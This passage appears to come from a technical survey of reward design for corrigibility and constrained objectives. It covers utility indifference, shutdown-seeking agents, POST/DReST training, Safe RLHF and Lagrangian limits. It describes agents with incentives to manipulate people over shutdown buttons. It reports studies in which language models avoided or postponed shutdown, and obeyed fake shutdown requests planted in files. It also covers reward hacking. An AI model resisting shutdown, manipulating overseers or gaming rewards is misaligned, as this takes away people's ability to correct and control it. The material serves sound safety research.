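Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the cleaning robot and shutting down is worth 4. The robot then has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. If shutting down were worth 20, the robot would have a reason to get the button pressed. Adding a compensation term of 6 to the original 4 makes the two outcomes equally valuable.

To see how strong these incentives are, suppose people press the button 50% of the time if the robot leaves them alone. The robot can lower that to 10% or raise it to 90% by giving up one unit of R.

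| Value of shutdown | Leave people alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Cause |

Any value between 7.75 and 10.25 works when manipulation reduces R by a full unit. If manipulation reduces R by only 0.1, the range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.02. A robot that gets better at manipulating people therefore needs a more exact balance. An agent that wants the button pressed can be as dangerous as one that wants to avoid a press, because if it can't reach the button, it may deliberately do harm to make people press it.

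Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a similar case with an agent that runs a car factory and plans perfectly. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button telling it to stop making petrol cars, and −2 points for each one afterwards. It can give up a tenth of its production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven rewards, from 0.5 to 3.5, for each electric car made after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was below 2.0, for an earlier press when it was above 2.0, and not at all when it was exactly 2.0.

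Even a correct shutdown value soon goes out of date. If the robot finds a second bin and continuing is now worth 15, a value of 10 is too low again. Holtman points out that letting people choose the value when they press the button does not help, because the agent would then lobby them over it.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's answer, utility indifference, is to have the agent calculate the balance itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch between two utility functions that the agent wants to preserve but wants neither to prevent nor to cause anyone to flip. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, U is still R if nobody presses, but after a press it becomes

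U = W + f(a), where f(a) = E[R | no press, a] − E[W | press, a].

Here a is the robot's first action, and E[R | no press, a] is the R it can expect after that action if nobody presses. The compensation term f(a) has two parts:

1. The bonus, E[R | no press, a], pays the robot what it would have expected to earn without a press. In the example this is 10, and it removes the reason to prevent a press.
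2. The penalty, E[W | press, a], takes away what the robot expects to get from shutting down. This is 4, and it removes the reason to cause a press.

The compensation is therefore 10 − 4 = 6. When somebody presses the button, the robot has already taken its first action, so f(a) is a constant and the robot maximises W by shutting down. Before the button is pressed, the robot expects 4 + 6 = 10 with a press and 10 without one. The expected utility of any first action is E[R | no press, a], however likely a press is. In the table, both kinds of manipulation now score 9 and leaving people alone scores 10. If continuing becomes worth 15, the compensation automatically rises to 11.

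The bonus has to be based on the reward the agent could get by avoiding the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the bonus equals the reward the agent would expect from the moment it reaches the button if it weren't shut down. Suppose the agent can get 6 points by taking the corridor with the button, or 10 by taking a detour around it. Shutting down in the corridor would give it only 6, so it takes the detour.

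### What exact balance removes

Under utility indifference, the robot won't give up any R to change the probability of a press. It therefore won't sabotage the button, but it also won't spend a minute repairing it.

The same indifference extends to whatever the robot builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, or save a little effort by leaving this out. With invented numbers:

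| Software | R without a press | W after a press | Compensation | U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

W assigns a very low value to runaway machinery, but the compensation term fully offsets that loss, so a gain of 0.01 in R is enough to determine the agent's choice. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

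In the version with f(a), the agent also plans as though nobody will press the button, because it ranks its first actions by E[R | no press, a]. Even if there is a 99% chance that the manager will switch the robot off at noon, the robot will still take the lift apart for a repair that lasts until evening.

The robot can also exploit the condition "no press". Suppose R is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the robot only watches the toss, its expected reward is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[R | no press, a] is 10, and the robot also receives 10 in compensation after tails. The trick works equally well if the good outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people press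 the button.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. The bonus would then be what the robot would have earned from the same coin toss without a press. After tails, that bonus is 0, so building the arm is worth 5 and has no advantage over watching. They think the machinery problem is harder, because compensating the agent for utility it destroys is central to the method.

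The choice of weight is thus a dilemma. A fixed value for shutdown leaves an incentive in one direction or the other, except where it happens to match the value of continuing. A term that always matches it also cancels the agent's reasons to look after the button. Adding explicit penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button does not appeal to Soares and colleagues either, since the agent would still search for some way of influencing people that the definition of deception missed. (Strictly ordered safety terms are a matter for "Priorities and constraints in place of a weighted sum".)

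### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman also uses compensation, but builds it into a layer around the agent's reward function, and the agent calculates the balancing amount when the shutdown button is pressed. He proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of "non-hostile universes" and claims that it meets all five requirements, including the one about other agents. The agent gains an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman also says that the design avoids some of the manipulation incentives found in 2015.

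If the claim holds, the machinery problem is not inherent in compensation. But a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and what happens after a successful attack is partly an open problem. Holtman also reports that an agent in his later work provably meets all five requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like, so the requirements may be incomplete.

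The layer is hard to apply to trained models because it transforms a utility function that the designer can write down, whereas a trained model's goals may differ from its reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that many shutdown proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents.

### Agents that want to shut down

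In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown an AI's goal instead of balancing the two branches. The AI would do useful work in order to be shut down, for example because people press the button once the job is done.

This proposal deliberately gives up the third requirement, which puts the agent in the bottom row of the first table. But it gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown button working, and the agent plans for the possibility of a press. The proposal does less to control helper machines, because an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what they do afterwards.

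The main objection, raised in the 2015 paper, is that such an agent may manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Much depends on whether honest work remains the easiest route to shutdown, which becomes harder to guarantee as an agent finds more routes. A simpler problem is that the agent may do no work at all. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that the agent designed by Martin and colleagues, for which termination counts as zero reward, would shut down at once if it could. People therefore have to keep the means of shutdown out of such an agent's reach.

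### Requests as information

An agent might also need no compensation if it treats a request to stop as evidence that continuing could be harmful. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Suppose the robot believes there is a 1% chance that continuing will cause a disaster worth −100, and otherwise expects 10. Continuing is then worth 8.9, more than the 4 for shutting down. If a request to stop raises the robot's estimate of the chance of disaster to 20%, continuing is worth −12, so the robot stops without compensation. It also has a reason to keep the button working, since a press might prevent a serious mistake.

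In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses this idea to argue against the claim that it's hard to design competent agents that will stop before causing a catastrophe. He adds that an agent can care about obeying requests for its own sake, and gives the example of his dog, which drops food it has found in the street when told to, even though it would rather eat it. Thorstad thinks failing to make an agent do everything people want is very different from making one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

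Soares and colleagues had already doubted this, because an agent learns from people only in the way its designers specified. If they told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it might experiment to find out which drugs produce the most, and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The disagreement is over how much an agent is likely to misunderstand about what people want. A request to stop will usually persuade an agent that understands most of it, but may have no effect on one that has misunderstood something basic, which is when a shutdown button matters most.

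### No preference between lives of different length

An earlier theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley helps explain why the compensation is so hard to balance. He proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. Cullen and colleagues point out that this and similar theorems assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

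Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping that assumption. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. A robot that satisfies POST may prefer binning two items to binning one when both lives are short, but it has no preference between either of these and binning five items in a long life.

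No utility function can describe this robot, because the long life would need the same utility as both short lives, whose utilities differ from each other. If the robot has no preference between a long and a short life, a small improvement to one of them does not create a preference. This is an advantage over utility indifference, where a bonus of 0.01 on one side tips the choice. Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference by behaviour, as choosing at random.

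Real plans seldom fix the date of shutdown, so Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Given plans that could lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses the one with the highest sum of

u(plan | length)

over all those lengths. Expected utility would multiply each term by its probability, but Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. Suppose the robot can resist shutdown, which raises the chance of a long life from 50% to 90% but costs one point in either life.

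| Plan | Value in a short life | Value in a long life | Expected utility | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not resist | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Resist | 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 11 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists. The neutral robot does not, because it behaves as if it could not affect the chance of shutdown.

Some of the failures identified in 2015 return in milder forms. Under the same rule, the robot won't spend resources to repair a broken shutdown button. It plans for early shutdown, but it can give a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown as much weight as a near certainty. The weight it gives each possible length of time before shutdown depends on the scale of the utilities for that length, so a designer or a training process still has to get those scales right.

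The formula also still allows a version of the coin trick. Suppose heads is worth 10 in a long life and 2 in a short one, and tails is worth nothing. If people press the button half the time whatever the coin shows, an agent that doesn't interfere scores 5 (no press) + 1 (press) = 6. If it uses a device that causes a press if and only if the coin lands tails, it scores 10 + 0 = 10.

A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later write-up of the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about helpers. A neutral agent will build them if they are useful enough at every length. But exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a training process that people could notice. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide helpers so that it could run longer. This is somewhat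 reassuring, but it depends on people watching.

#### A reward for varied choices

To train agents towards POST, Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward scheme called DReST. The agent plays many rounds in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

δ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

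k is the number of available trajectory lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the highest coin total possible at that length, gives the best short trajectory and the best long trajectory the same basic reward of 1.

With δ = 0.9 and two possible round lengths, the most an agent can earn in the fifth round after four long ones is 0.81 if it is long again and 1.23 if it is short. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley et al. prove that every policy that maximises expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

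Cullen and colleagues extended this from a single grid to 200 unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with DReST collected 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinarily trained agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices reduced overfitting. The DReST agents also varied their choice of length considerably, while the ordinary agents scored zero for variation.

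In a first test with a small Llama language model, training cut the share of cases in which it chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. With two options, 47% could simply mean that the model had learned to toss a coin. The later write-up tests two larger models on prompts where delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at every length:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
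|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% before, 30% after | 59% before, 1% after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% before, 23% after | 53% before, 0% after |

Both models ended well below 50%, so random choice alone doesn't explain the change. In control tests, Qwen was still willing to influence shutdown when this improved the score at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant even then, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule. All of these tests used written multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if it could resist shutdown.

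Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices performance. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, yet both agents would get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each life only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that an agent following Neutrality+ can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but they have not yet tested this claim.

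### Shutdown requests to current models

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved mathematics problems until they received a message that asking for another problem would lead to their shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions account for much of the effect, and that nothing in the task resembled a catastrophe.

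A later study removes some of the ambiguity. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of programming and command-line work and gave seven models a tool to verify the sender. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

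Some models verified a shutdown request and kept working anyway. In 12% to 26% of refusals, the models put the task first, and in others they said the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown, giving the reason that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". One would expect such reasons from an agent that values finishing its task and gets no compensation for stopping, although stated reasons don't establish why the models kept working.

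Models can also obey shutdown requests that they should ignore. In tests without the verification tool, Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen, which had ignored nearly half the genuine requests on command-line tasks when it couldn't verify them, never stopped.

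## Priorities and constraints in place of a weighted sum

A designer may believe that no amount of finished work justifies ignoring a request to stop. Under R + λW, enough extra work outweighs the request at any finite λ, unless R has an upper limit. To avoid such trades, designers can set a limit on one term and maximise the other, rank the terms in strict order, or combine them so that a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

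In the litter and plants example, the available outcomes are A = (10, 0), C = (0, 10) and D = (4, 5), where the first number counts litter and the second counts plants. The robot never chooses D, whatever weight it gives the plants.

### A limit on one term

A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, one of them sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. With a single cost, the problem is to

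maximise expected R, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the second quantity is something the designer wants more of, the limit becomes expected W ≥ d.

The usual method turns this back into a sum, R + λ(W − d). The weight λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. After each update of the policy, the algorithm sets

new λ = max(0, λ + α(d − W)),

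where W is the current policy's average and α is a step size. The weight rises while the policy misses the limit and falls once the policy exceeds it.

Suppose the office manager wants at least 3 plants watered per shift on average, and α is 0.01. While λ is below 1, the robot chooses A and waters nothing, and λ rises by 0.03 per update. Once λ passes 1, the robot switches to C and waters ten plants, and λ falls by 0.07 per update. λ therefore stays close to 1, with the robot choosing A in 70% of updates and C in 30%. The average outcome is (7, 3), and no policy can collect more litter while averaging three plants. But the plants go unwatered on most days, and the robot never chooses D.

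Fixing λ at 1 would not reproduce this result. A, C and every mixture of them would then score the same, so the reward would not favor the 70:30 mixture. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* makes the general point that a fixed reward that depends only on states and actions cannot express every goal in a class that includes constrained problems.

In the example, only the average over many updates meets the limit, and the last policy is always extreme. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a weakness of the method, which guarantees that the averages converge but not that the final policy and multiplier do. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to provide a guarantee for the final policy.

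An impossible limit causes a different failure. If the manager requires the robot to water 12 plants but it can water only 10, λ keeps rising and litter becomes negligible by comparison. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents an algorithm that detects such cases and finds the policy that violates the limits least.

The word "Lagrangian" doesn't always imply a limit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for penalties with fixed multipliers and states that it does not solve a constrained problem.

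#### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model should give harmful answers a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0.

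They first wrote the limit as a cost of at most 0 for every answer. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added a constant to control how often harmful answers occur. Under an average, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 8. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each answer separately and counts it as safe only if its cost is at most 0.

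After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the model more helpful. But each round brought new preference data, and later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

A better test of the multiplier compares it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted weight. In theory, though, some fixed weight leads to the same policy as the limit does, because training also included a KL penalty, which gives each weight a single best policy. The multiplier removes the need to search for that weight, and may also avoid some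 problems during training.

The limit also applies to the cost model's estimate of harm rather than to actual harm. In the third round, the cost model misclassified the safety of about one in seven test answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

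Several successors change the limit or how training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, updates the logarithm of the weight λ, so λ can shrink but never reaches zero.

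#### Limits at the point where a reward stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues use limits to guard against overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for wording similar to a human reply and another for matching the reply's intent, such as asking a question. When either reward rises past a certain value, which they call its proxy point, the quality of the text declines. They measured quality with other automatic scores, not human judgments.

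Their best methods reverse the usual roles by making closeness to the original model the objective and requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. One version required each reward to be at least at its proxy point. The other required it to be exactly there and let the multiplier become negative, so that training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. Both beat a fixed weighting, with the exact version slightly ahead. The exact version also stayed more stable than the fixed weighting when training ran three times as long.

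The results depended heavily on the thresholds. When they were set 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Setting them 10% too high left the KL term with too little influence, and the model overoptimised both rewards. Because the two rewards were correlated, the right threshold for one also depended on the other. Finding the right thresholds required at least occasional access to the true measure of quality.

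#### A newer test

Li and colleagues tried to counter multi-reward hacking with an adjustable weight that enforces a limit of this kind, requiring at least half the answers to earn the extra reward. The table shows the share of correct answers when the extra reward was given for answers that were negative numbers. The last row is for the lower of the two rewards.

| Training | Qwen, 1.7B | Qwen, 4B | Llama, 3B | Llama, 8B |
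|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 4.8% | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| Correctness only | 31.0% | 50.3% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Correctness, with a limit | 2.5% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| The lower of the two | 21.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 12.1% |

The threshold was part of the problem. Only about 5% of the true answers in the Qwen models' data are negative, so a model that meets the limit must get at least 45% of the problems wrong. But these models went far beyond what the limit required, giving negative answers more than 90% of the time. The cleaning robot goes back to litter whenever λ falls, but the models had presumably stopped writing worked solutions and so could not return to them.

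This result is limited evidence against Moskovitz and colleagues' method, because Li and colleagues borrowed the multiplier but dropped the objective of staying close to the original model. That objective might have slowed the collapse. The result also varied with the extra reward. With the brevity reward, both Llama models kept more than 60% of their answers correct under the limit, compared with 77% with correctness alone.

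### Strict priority

Under a lexicographic rule, the agent compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. The robot chooses C if plants come first and A if litter comes first. The designer doesn't have to say how many plants an item of litter is worth, and the units don't matter.

Exact ties are rare when an agent compares averages, so the second objective may never affect its choice. If the robot could water 9.9 plants and bin five items of litter on average, the strict rule would still choose C, giving up five items of litter for a tenth of a plant. One remedy is slack, which treats all options within, say, 0.2 plants of the best as tied. Choices then depend on which other options are available. If the robot finds a way to water 10.15 plants and bin nothing, the option with 9.9 plants no longer counts as tied. Another remedy is to cap the first objective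 at a level that is good enough. With a cap of three plants, C and D tie, and the robot chooses D because it bins more litter.

Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond, Charlie Griffin and Alessandro Abate developed learning algorithms for such rules in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The algorithms maximise the first reward, then the second as far as the first allows, and so on. The researchers prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense. The proof does not address whether the first reward measures what the designer cares about.

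Aran Nayebi applies strict priorities to the shutdown problem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His agent's utility function has five terms, in order of priority: deference to people, a usable off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and a bounded task reward. Weights set far enough apart enforce this order. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a one-round game in which a person may switch it off. For longer tasks, and for agents that build other agents, he proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation, even if training gets the terms slightly wrong and the agent plans imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules.

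#### Why no utility function matches it

Strict priority violates an axiom of expected utility called continuity. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the axiom says that some gamble between X and Z must be better than Y, provided that X is likely enough. Suppose an upright table has strict priority over litter:

- X: the table stands, and the robot bins ten items.
- Y: the table stands, and the robot bins eight.
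- Z: the table falls, and the robot bins ten.

Any chance of Z, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse than Y, because the table is then slightly less likely to stand. No utility function can therefore represent these preferences.

A large weight can imitate strict priority if R is bounded and the values of W differ by at least some minimum amount. The weight must exceed the range of R divided by the smallest gap in W. In the litter example, R runs from 0 to 10 and W changes by 1 if the table falls, so a weight of 11 ranks all certain outcomes as strict priority would. This is one reason a bounded task reward is useful in a design like Nayebi's.

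Probabilities break the second condition, because the difference in risk between two policies can be arbitrarily small. With a weight of 11, the robot accepts a 5% higher risk to the table in exchange for one more item of litter. To stop it from accepting an extra one-in-a-million risk for ten items, the designer needs a weight above 10 million. At that weight, standing next to the table all day to cut the risk by two in a million is worth more than 20 points, twice the value of a full shift of litter. Under true strict priority, any reduction in risk is worth giving up the whole shift. A capable agent can nearly always find one more thing to check, so it may never start work.

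Large weights magnify mistakes too. At 10 million, an error of one in a million in the estimated risk counts for as much as ten items of litter. Strict priority therefore seems better suited to conditions that an agent can meet completely, such as obeying a stop command that has already arrived, than to outcomes that it can only make more likely. (Trust-anchored gating is milder, since a large gain in brevity can still outweigh a small loss of correctness.)

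### Caps, minimums and targets

Taking square roots made D win in the earlier example, and capping W does too. If the robot maximises R + λ × min(W, 3), A scores 10, D scores 4 + 3λ and C scores 3λ, so D wins at any weight above 2. Watering 20,000 plants earns no more than watering three, but the robot may still keep working to make it more certain that three are watered, like the agents that kept adding defences around a bounded reward.

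A soft minimum is a gradual version of ranking each outcome by the worse of its two scores:

−(1/k) × log(exp(−kR) + exp(−kW)).

When k is large, this is almost exactly the lower of R and W. When k is close to zero, it ranks outcomes by the average of R and W. The robot chooses D if k is above about 0.04 and goes back to A or C below that. The designer also has to put both terms on a common scale, since otherwise it is unclear which one is worse.

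*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses a hard minimum to train models that play characters. Each answer gets a score of 0 or 1 for each of format, length and diversity, and the reward is the lowest of the three scores. An answer that fails any test therefore gets no reward, which the report describes as a conjunction of hard constraints. A minimum makes sense when one answer can pass every test.

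In Li and colleagues' table, a correct answer could earn the extra reward only on the few problems with a negative solution, so the minimum gave the models nothing to learn from on the rest. The smaller Qwen model stalled, and the other three apparently learned from those few problems that negative answers were rewarded. When the extra reward was for brevity instead, correct answers could earn both rewards, and the Llama models did much better, reasoning within the 128-token limit and getting 55% to 62% of their answers right.

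A satisficing agent accepts any outcome that is good enough, for example one where it bins at least three items of litter and waters at least three plants. Of the three outcomes, only D qualifies. But the agent has no preference among acceptable outcomes, so it would have no reason to reject a plan that bins five items and waters five plants while flooding the basement.

Set points penalise an excess as well as a shortfall. If the targets are six items and five plants, and the penalty is the squared distance from each, D loses 4 points, A loses 41 and C loses 61. Moskovitz and colleagues tried a reward of this form, with the proxy points as targets. It did worse than their two best methods, and they note that the designer must still choose how to weight the separate penalties.

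A model can also fail to pursue a balanced objective it has been given. In the BioBlue experiments (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep quantities near set points, or to balance objectives with diminishing returns, over many steps. The models often behaved sensibly at first, then drifted into maximising one quantity without limit.

### The rules on one example

The table compares the rules on A, C and D, first unchanged and then with a small risk added. In the risky version, the tap fails once in a million shifts and leaves every plant dry, unless the robot guards it all day. A robot that guards the tap waters five plants and bins nothing.

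| Rule | What the designer must supply | Choice | Choice with the risky tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R + λW | An exchange rate | A or C | A or C |
| At least 3 plants on average | A threshold | A on 70% of shifts, C on 30% | Almost the same |
| At least 3 plants on every shift | A threshold | D | Guard the tap |
| Plants first | An order | C | C |
| Plants first, capped at 3 | An order and a cap | D | Guard the tap |
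| The lower of R and W | A common scale | D | D |
| Targets of 6 and 5 | Two targets and a weight for each miss | D | D |

The rules that need the least information either lead to extreme choices, as a bare order does, or use an average that hides them. The rules that protect the plants on every shift choose D unless there is a risk that only constant guarding can remove, in which case they give up all the litter. The minimum and the targets handle that risk better because they still trade a tiny chance of dry plants against litter, but a designer who wanted an absolute guarantee was trying to avoid that trade.

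The obvious way to fix the limit on every shift is to require three plants on only 99.9% of shifts. The robot then returns to D, but it can now gain by ignoring the plants and choosing A on almost one shift in a thousand.
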